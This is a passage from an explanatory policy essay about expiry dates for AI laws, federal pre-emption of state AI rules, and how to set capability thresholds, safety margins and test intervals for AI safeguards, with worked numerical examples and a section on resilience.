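A longer ban can delay a state's response to a new harm. Suppose a harm becomes clear three years into a ban, and a state needs two years to pass a law and prepare to enforce it. The House version barred enforcement but not legislation, so the state could do this work while the ban was in force. Unless Congress lifted the ban early, people in that state would wait seven years for protection under a ten-year ban. Under a five-year ban they would wait two years, the same as with no ban. But if the harm became clear in the first year, even a five-year ban would at least double the wait.

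A short ban may also last longer than its stated term. Cruz cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 as a model. That law barred states from taxing internet access for three years, but Congress renewed the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016.

Attempts to pre-empt state AI laws soon resumed. In September 2025 Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced a bill with a five-year moratorium. Republican leaders then tried and failed to attach pre-emption to the annual defence bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, and officials to draft a national law that would override conflicting state rules. The order has no expiry date, but any later president can revoke it.

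A moratorium on state AI laws with no federal standard leaves people with only existing general law until it ends. If a national standard replaces state duties with federal ones, people keep some protection, and the main uncertainty is whether Congress will update those duties.

### The case for expiry dates

Laws tend to stay in force because repealing them takes time and a majority. A sunset clause puts that burden on the law's supporters, who must win a new vote to keep it. In a 2007 article, the legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued that temporary laws can improve decisions about new risks because legislators can act now and decide again when they know more. A temporary law can also provide some of that knowledge by showing how people respond to it.

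Sofia Ranchordás, another legal scholar, argues that sunset clauses and experimental rules, which regulators try on a limited scale and then evaluate, help law keep pace with fast-changing technologies. Both need a plan for collecting evidence, because legislators who set an expiry date without one may know no more when the law expires than when they passed it.

In 1994 the US Congress banned certain semi-automatic "assault weapons" for ten years. Shortly before the ban expired in September 2004, the criminologist Christopher Koper, in a study for the Justice Department, still could not clearly credit it with reducing gun violence. This was partly because Congress had exempted the weapons and large magazines that people already owned, so the supply had shrunk slowly. The AI Act's exemption for existing systems could similarly make its early effects hard to detect.

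Critics of sunset clauses also object that renewal can become routine. Congress created a tax credit for business research in 1981 and extended it 16 times before making it permanent in 2015. The legal scholar Rebecca Kysar argues that temporary tax provisions also serve politicians, because the companies that benefit must keep lobbying and donating as each deadline approaches.

Expiry dates can weaken investment even when legislators promptly renew the law. A US federal tax credit for wind power was due to end with 2012, and Congress renewed it at the start of January 2013. New wind capacity still fell from about 13 gigawatts in 2012 to 1 in 2013, because developers had rushed to finish projects before the deadline and had not planned new ones for a year in which they might receive no credit. A temporary duty to audit AI models could have a similar effect. Firms would be less willing to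 train auditors and build testing tools if demand for audits might disappear in two years.

### What happened when laws expired

Colorado passed the first general sunset law in the US in 1976, and about three dozen states had one by the early 1980s. These laws typically end an agency or licensing board on a set date unless the legislature renews it after a review. Several states later suspended or repealed them, partly because the reviews took so much time.

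Texas kept its system and, by its own count, has abolished or merged about 90 agencies since 1977. Most agencies survive their reviews, often with changes to how they work. This could be because the reviews are weak or because most agencies are useful, so survival rates alone do not show whether the system works. Occupational licensing offers clearer evidence that sunset reviews can be weak. Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons (2015) found only eight cases in about forty years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation, even though many states had sunset reviews for that purpose. People in a licensed trade care far more about the result than their customers do, and they turn up to defend licensing.

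Texas has also come close to losing agencies by accident. In 2017 a routine bill to extend several boards, including the one that licenses doctors, got caught up in a dispute over unrelated measures, and the governor had to call a special session to save them. Two years later legislators failed to renew the state's plumbing board, and the governor kept it alive using emergency powers that dated from Hurricane Harvey.

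Surveillance laws provide evidence for both sides. Congress gave 16 provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It repeatedly extended the other two, one of which let the government obtain business records. Officials had secretly used that power since 2006 to collect the phone records of most Americans, so the public debated the renewals of 2010 and 2011 without knowing about the collection.

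Edward Snowden, a government contractor, revealed the programme in 2013. The power was due to expire in June 2015 unless Congress voted to renew it. Congress let it lapse for a day, then restored it in a law that ended the bulk collection. Gersen's theory fits this episode well, since new information arrived and the deadline forced legislators to respond to it. But the government had kept that information secret until Snowden leaked it. AI companies similarly hold much of the evidence about their own models, so an expiry date in an AI law is more useful if the law also requires them to disclose that evidence.

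The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shows how a law can expire when hardly anyone wants it to. It protects companies from lawsuits for sharing information about cyberattacks with each other and the government. It was due to expire on 30 September 2025. Both parties broadly supported renewal, and a House committee had unanimously approved a ten-year extension. But Senator Rand Paul, who chaired the responsible Senate committee, opposed a simple renewal, and a wider budget dispute shut down much of the government on 1 October. The law lapsed for six weeks.

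Congress then restored the law retroactively in a temporary spending bill, but only until 30 January 2026. It is hard to know how much sharing stopped, but companies deciding in October whether to report an attack could not be sure that Congress would later protect them. The lapse reflected a crowded legislative calendar and one senator's objections rather than any new evidence about the law.

### Protective rules and bans on rules

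Expiry ends the protection provided by a rule such as a duty to test AI models, but it gives states back the power to protect people if the expiring law is a ban on state AI laws. Whether a law should have an expiry date therefore depends on whether ending it too early or keeping it too long would do more damage if legislators failed to act at the deadline.

| Law at the deadline, if legislators do nothing | If the danger is serious | If the danger is small |
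|---|---|---|
| Protective rule with a sunset clause | People lose protection they need | Companies escape a needless duty |
| Protective rule without one | Protection continues | Companies keep paying for little benefit |
| Ban on state rules with a sunset clause | States can respond | States may pass needless rules |
| Ban on state rules without one | States cannot respond | Companies avoid needless state rules |

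A rough calculation helps to choose. Let *p* be the probability that protection is still needed at the deadline, L the loss if it is missing when needed, and C the cost of having it when it is not. Let *s* be the probability that legislators are deadlocked and do nothing, and assume that otherwise they decide correctly. For a protective rule:

expected loss with a sunset clause = *s* × *p* × L

expected loss without one = *s* × (1 − *p*) × C

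Suppose *s* is 40%, *p* is 30%, L is 100 and C is 10. The expected loss is 12 with a sunset clause and 2.8 without one. If the chance of deadlock is the same either way, it cancels out, and the sunset clause is better only when *p* is below C/(C + L), here about 9%. For a ban on state rules, the expected loss is 2.8 if the ban expires and 12 if it continues. Someone who thinks a missing safeguard would be much more damaging than a needless one should therefore want protective rules to continue by default and bans on rules to expire.

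The strongest argument against this conclusion is that a deadline can reduce deadlock. If a sunset clause cut the chance of inaction from 40% to 5%, the expected loss from a temporary protective rule would fall to 1.5, below the 2.8 for a permanent one. The 2015 surveillance reform gives this argument some support, since it might not have passed without a deadline. But Congress let the cybersecurity law lapse even though few members wanted that, which suggests that 5% is optimistic.

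C also differs between rules. It is small for a duty to report incidents, but it could be very large for a pause on AI development that delayed new medicines. A sunset clause therefore makes more sense for a pause than for a reporting duty, provided that lighter safeguards continue after the pause ends.

Legislators can also require a fresh decision without letting protection lapse. The AI Act gives the Commission several powers for five years at a time, including the power to amend the compute threshold for large models. The current period began on 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on its use of these powers at least nine months before the period ends, or by about November 2028. The powers then renew automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects by about May 2029, so they continue if the two institutions are deadlocked or busy.

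A ban on state AI laws would need the reverse arrangement, in which it ends on schedule unless Congress votes to extend it. Congress could also add a state trigger to the expiry date, so that the ban ends early and automatically if a serious AI incident occurs. States could then respond without needing another vote in Congress.

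## Setting a threshold, a safety margin and a review interval: a worked example

Anyone who writes a state trigger into a law or a company policy has to choose the level at which it fires, how far that level is below the dangerous one, and how often to check. A hypothetical rule would require a developer to be able to stop organised criminals from stealing its model weights before any of its models can do a month of skilled software work unaided.

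Suppose the rule uses METR's task time horizon to measure this ability and treats 167 hours, a month of full-time work, as the dangerous level. Nobody has shown that danger begins there. When a quick test puts a model at the trigger level, the developer runs a full evaluation, which takes four months, and then builds the new security, which takes another six. The response time is therefore ten months.

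### How early the trigger must fire

If ability grows by doubling, the safety margin, expressed as a ratio, is:

dangerous level ÷ trigger level = 2^(response time ÷ doubling time)

At the 3.6-month doubling time that METR measured in 2026, ten months is 2.8 doublings, so ability grows almost sevenfold while the developer responds. The trigger must therefore be set at about one-seventh of the dangerous level, or 24 hours. At the older seven-month doubling time, ten months is 1.4 doublings, and the trigger can be set at about two-fifths of that level, or 62 hours.

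Choosing the wrong pace has unequal consequences. With a 24-hour trigger and slow progress, the developer finishes about nine months early. With a 62-hour trigger and fast progress, it gets five months of warning and finishes five months late.

### How often to test

The calculation so far assumes that someone notices as soon as a model reaches the trigger level. If the developer tests at intervals, a model could cross that level just after a test and go unnoticed until the next one. With yearly tests, ability could rise tenfold at the faster pace, or threefold at the slower one, before anyone notices. The safety margin has to cover the longest possible wait between tests as well as the time needed to respond.

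| Time between tests | Margin needed, 3.6-month doubling | Trigger level | Margin needed, 7-month doubling | Trigger level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous testing | 6.9 | 24 hours | 2.7 | 62 hours |
| 1 month | 8.3 | 20 hours | 3.0 | 56 hours |
| 3 months | 12 | 14 hours | 3.6 | 46 hours |
| 6 months | 22 | 7.7 hours | 4.9 | 34 hours |
| 12 months | 69 | 2.4 hours | 8.8 | 19 hours |

At the faster pace, a developer that moves from quarterly to half-yearly tests, as Anthropic did in 2024, needs nearly twice the margin. With yearly tests, the trigger would have to be set at 2.4 hours, a level that public models passed in 2025. Sarma and colleagues also warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s.

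A developer can test frequently if the first test is quick. METR says a time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, so a developer could run this test every month and reserve the four-month evaluation for models that reach the trigger.

Developers can also schedule tests by progress instead of by the calendar. In its first Frontier Safety Framework (2024), Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. The company's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a reason to prefer this, since it assumes that general capabilities grow fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort, but doesn't assume that they grow smoothly over time. If AI starts to speed up research, a three-month interval could suddenly become too long, while tests scheduled by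 those inputs would automatically come sooner.

### Measurement error and sudden jumps

Developers who follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, must set a safety margin. According to the passage quoted in *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), the margin must allow for capabilities improving after an assessment, errors in the assessment, and people getting round safeguards. The passage gives no figures, so each company has to work out how large the margin should be.

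Task time horizons have a large measurement error. One of the measure's main authors, writing for METR (2026), says it is usually about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A 20% correction could take a model's estimate from 27 hours to 22, back below a 24-hour trigger. The rule therefore needs to specify whether a later correction cancels an alarm.

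Other corrections would raise the estimates. METR calculates how long a task takes using only the people who finished it. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed attempts as well raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If that adjustment is right, then at the faster pace the developer in the example has one to two months less warning than it thinks.

The estimates also depend on which tasks are used. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% when METR enlarged its task set in January 2026. The new tasks also narrowed the uncertainty. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval fell from about 21 hours to about 12, even though the central estimate rose slightly. If a trigger fires when the top of the interval crosses the threshold, developers have a reason to pay for better tests, because imprecise results set it off sooner.

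Ability can also jump. Cotra notes that the longest measured horizon went from about 5 hours with Opus 4.5 to about 12 with Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. A 3.6-month doubling time would have given about 8 hours. The estimates are too imprecise to show how much of the difference was real.

Google DeepMind's paper argues that the less predictable progress is, the wider safety margins must be, until protection becomes impractical. It considers sudden improvements tolerable if they are not too large, frequent or general. A review done for the paper found only a few tasks on which models had gone from chance to above 90% in one step. The two examples it discusses involved roughly a tenfold increase in training compute, which suggests that testing after smaller increases would catch many jumps partway. But the paper warns that someone outside the company could find a better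 way to use a released model, giving its users abilities that nobody had tested.

The table shows what happens to the 24-hour trigger at the faster pace when the developer has made no allowance for these problems.

| Problem | Warning time | How late the security is |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | On time |
| The test shows half the model's true ability | 6.4 months | 3.6 months |
| The next model is twice as able as the trend implies | 6.4 months | 3.6 months |
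| Both | 2.8 months | 7.2 months |
| Both, and the crossing comes just after a quarterly test | None | More than 10 months |
| The doubling time halves when the trigger fires | 5 months | 5 months |

Each unexpected factor of two in ability shortens the warning by one doubling time. On the slower trend, a doubling time is seven months and the margin is already narrower. If a test showed half of the models' true ability and that ability then suddenly doubled, models would become dangerous four months before the 62-hour trigger fired.

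The last row is a real possibility, since AI may speed up its own development. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gave a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. These forecasters have changed their dates before, but the pace could change while a developer is in the middle of its ten-month response.

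### The cost of a wide margin

To allow for quarterly tests, a twofold measurement error and a twofold jump, the margin has to be a factor of about 49 at the faster pace and 14 at the slower. The trigger would then fire at 3.4 hours or about 12 hours, respectively. Public models had passed the first level by the end of 2025, and Opus 4.6 roughly reached the second in February 2026, so a margin wide enough to cover all three problems produces a trigger that has already fired. Even the 24-hour trigger, which makes no allowance for error, had fired by November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours.

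A trigger set this low will also raise false alarms, because a model can do well on METR's tasks without being able to do a month of real work. METR's author notes that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. Long projects also usually involve working with other people, which none of the tasks tested. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), six leading models attempted tasks from Epoch AI's own work that November, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

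*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that further testing might show they had crossed a threshold. Acting on every such warning would be expensive, particularly for small companies. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, describes AI companies with fewer than 30 employees. One person told him that introducing the required security might mean halting research and moving the whole team onto the task.

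### Splitting the response into steps

A developer can reduce this cost by starting cheap work early and delaying expensive work, as the Bangladesh flood scheme did. Suppose the developer spends the first four of the six months of building on preparation (hiring specialists, ordering equipment and designing the new systems) and the last two moving all research onto locked-down machines, which slows every project. Suppose also that the full evaluation costs 1, the preparation 3 and the final move 20, and that the evaluation shows 60% of alarms are false.

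| Response to the trigger | Time needed | Trigger level at the faster pace | Average cost per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate first, then build everything | 10 months | 24 hours | 10.2 |
| Evaluate and build everything at once | 6 months | 53 hours | 24 |
| Evaluate while preparing, then make the final move if the evaluation confirms the danger | 6 months | 53 hours | 12 |

Preparing during the evaluation saves four months and adds only 1.8 to the cost of each alarm. It also lets the developer set the trigger at 53 hours instead of 24, which should produce fewer false alarms. At the faster pace, public models would reach 53 hours around March 2027. Allowing for a twofold measurement error would lower the trigger to 26 hours, just below the level public models had reached in November 2026. But crossing that trigger would commit the developer only to the evaluation and the preparation,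 at a cost of 4.

The saving disappears if the evaluation is inconclusive after four months and the developer waits for better evidence, because the final move needs all of the remaining two months. The rule should therefore require the move unless the evaluation shows that the alarm was false. It should also cover the case where the test has run out of hard tasks. Painter expects it to become harder to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and suggests that some triggers may have to use other evidence, such as incident reports or how people use the models.

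### Responses slower than any warning

Some responses take much longer than ten months. A government might need three years to set up an agency that can evaluate advanced models, because it has to pass a law, recruit staff and negotiate access. At a 3.6-month doubling time, three years is ten doublings, which requires a margin of about 1,000. A trigger for a 167-hour danger would have had to fire when models could do ten-minute tasks, around 2024. Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly any more difficult for AI in this range, so crossing the ten-minute level would have meant little. At the slower pace, the trigger would have fired at 4.7 hours, which models reached in late 2025.

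A developer cannot calculate a safety margin for a safeguard without knowing how long the safeguard would take to build. Nobody knows this for security against the most capable state hackers, and RAND has described such security as not yet possible. Painter says experts disagree about how long a company could hold out against a determined state.

Safety research has the same problem. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power between customers, better models and safety research. A regulator caps the monthly risk of catastrophe and limits how late each advance can be, so that rivals do not overtake the laboratory. In Gan's scenario, the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so safety research must halve the danger almost six times. That takes about 17 months even if the laboratory devotes all its computing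 power to safety.

If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, it would take about 34 months, but the scenario allows only 30. Nobody has measured that productivity, and the model's figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgments. Gan also shows that a pause cannot undo an earlier breach of the cap.

The model suggests that customers could lose fairly little if safety research starts early. Because the laboratory's computing power quadruples every year, after a first year spent on safety it needs only an eighth of its computing power, instead of half, to develop models at the original pace. On Gan's central assumptions, the plan of this kind with the smallest loss begins with seven and a half months of safety research, and customers lose 4.1% of the value of five years of AI services.

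### RAND's division of policies

If no trigger can give enough warning, policymakers have to decide without one. In their report for RAND, Sarma and colleagues divide policies by how much they depend on when advanced AI arrives. Some are useful whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as building technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate models, systems for tracking trends and forums for international coordination. Others make sense only if policymakers expect a particular timeline, such as strict near-term safety requirements if they expect advanced AI soon, or a wait-and-see approach to jobs if they don't.

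They also match policies to the evidence that should activate them.

| Policy | Evidence that should activate it | Treatment of timing |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | Demonstrated capabilities, tested before release | Assume the shortest plausible timeline |
| Research, infrastructure and training of specialists | None; support should be continuous | Ignore forecasts of arrival dates |
| Help for workers | Job losses, wages and productivity | Respond to events, but build the capacity in advance |

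To leave a safety margin, the demonstration in the first row has to be of a weaker ability that comes before the dangerous one.

In a RAND paper, Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners revisit their assumptions when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks, or when more than half of AI research is substantially automated. If "several weeks" means at least 80 hours of work, models on the faster trend would reach the 167-hour level less than four months later. That would leave enough time to revise a plan, but not to carry out even the six-month response in the example.

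Help for workers also has a long response time. Officials can see unemployment rise before they act, but Sarma and colleagues point out that retraining programmes and portable benefits take years to legislate and set up. Governments can use a state trigger to start payments, but they have to build the system before the trigger fires.

### Preparing without a trigger

The usual argument for preparing unconditionally is that preparing too late is worse than preparing too early. If advanced AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, people could be using dangerous models without safeguards. A government that prepares early will, if advanced AI doesn't arrive until 2050, have paid for evaluators and monitoring that were probably useful anyway.

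Sarma and colleagues also give reasons not to rely too heavily on this argument. Money spent on speculative dangers cannot be spent on present ones. Compliance costs favour large companies over start-ups, and restrictions can hold back defensive uses of AI. These drawbacks are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. Taken to extremes, the argument could justify almost any precaution, since there is always some small chance of catastrophe.

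They resolve this by favouring measures that are useful in many different futures. That works well for a small evaluation agency, but people can easily claim that a favourite project is "useful in any future". A stricter test compares preparing early with waiting for a trigger before responding. Preparing early prevents additional harm only if the danger arrives before a triggered response would be ready, so in the cost-loss rule *p* becomes the chance that the danger arrives first and C the extra cost of starting now.

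Suppose an agency costs $50 million a year, and starting it now would mean running it for seven years longer than necessary, for an extra $350 million. With a 10% chance that an agency set up after a trigger would be too late, starting now is worthwhile if having the agency in time would prevent more than $3.5 billion in losses. With a 2% chance, it would have to prevent more than $17.5 billion. Moving every small laboratory onto machines that a hostile state cannot break into would cost far more and might not work, so justifying it requires much stronger evidence.

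### Resilience as an alternative

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who reject probabilities of catastrophe as a basis for policy, would rely much less on thresholds for models. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they recommend improving resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. For example, they argue that filters in the recipient's email system are a better defence against phishing than restrictions on the model, because a request for a persuasive email usually doesn't show whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster.

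Resilience is useful when forecasts are poor because measures such as better email filters and faster software repairs also protect against models that are untested, stolen or made by companies that ignore the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restricting advanced AI to a few companies is hard to enforce and makes society more fragile, because a failure at one of them could affect everyone. Defenders need access to capable models too, for instance to find flaws in their own software before attackers do.

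Resilience would raise the dangerous level. If better-protected software meant that a model became dangerous only when it could do two months of work instead of one, every deadline would come one doubling time later, which is seven months at the slower pace but only 3.6 at the faster. To keep up at the faster pace, defenders would have to double the dangerous level more than three times a year. They might manage this where they can use the same AI as the attackers, as in finding software flaws, but probably not where the defence depends on building vaccine factories or replacing old hospital computers.

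In a 2025 reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander and members of the AI Futures Project argued that AI could advance too quickly for society to put off preparing for risks that still look speculative. Resilience is weakest against harms that people cannot recover from. A bank can refund fraud victims and improve its filters, but nobody could learn from a first mistake that permanently ended human control over AI. Google DeepMind's paper describes emergency efforts after each surprise as too expensive to sustain as a general strategy.

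How much weight to give resilience therefore depends on the harm. For fraud and most cyberattacks, where damage comes in many separate incidents, resilience may protect people better than a threshold whose safety margin nobody can calculate. For an irreversible harm, a threshold with a large safety margin is still worth having, even if it fires too early. Much of the work of building resilience takes years, so governments that choose it have to start before any trigger fires.
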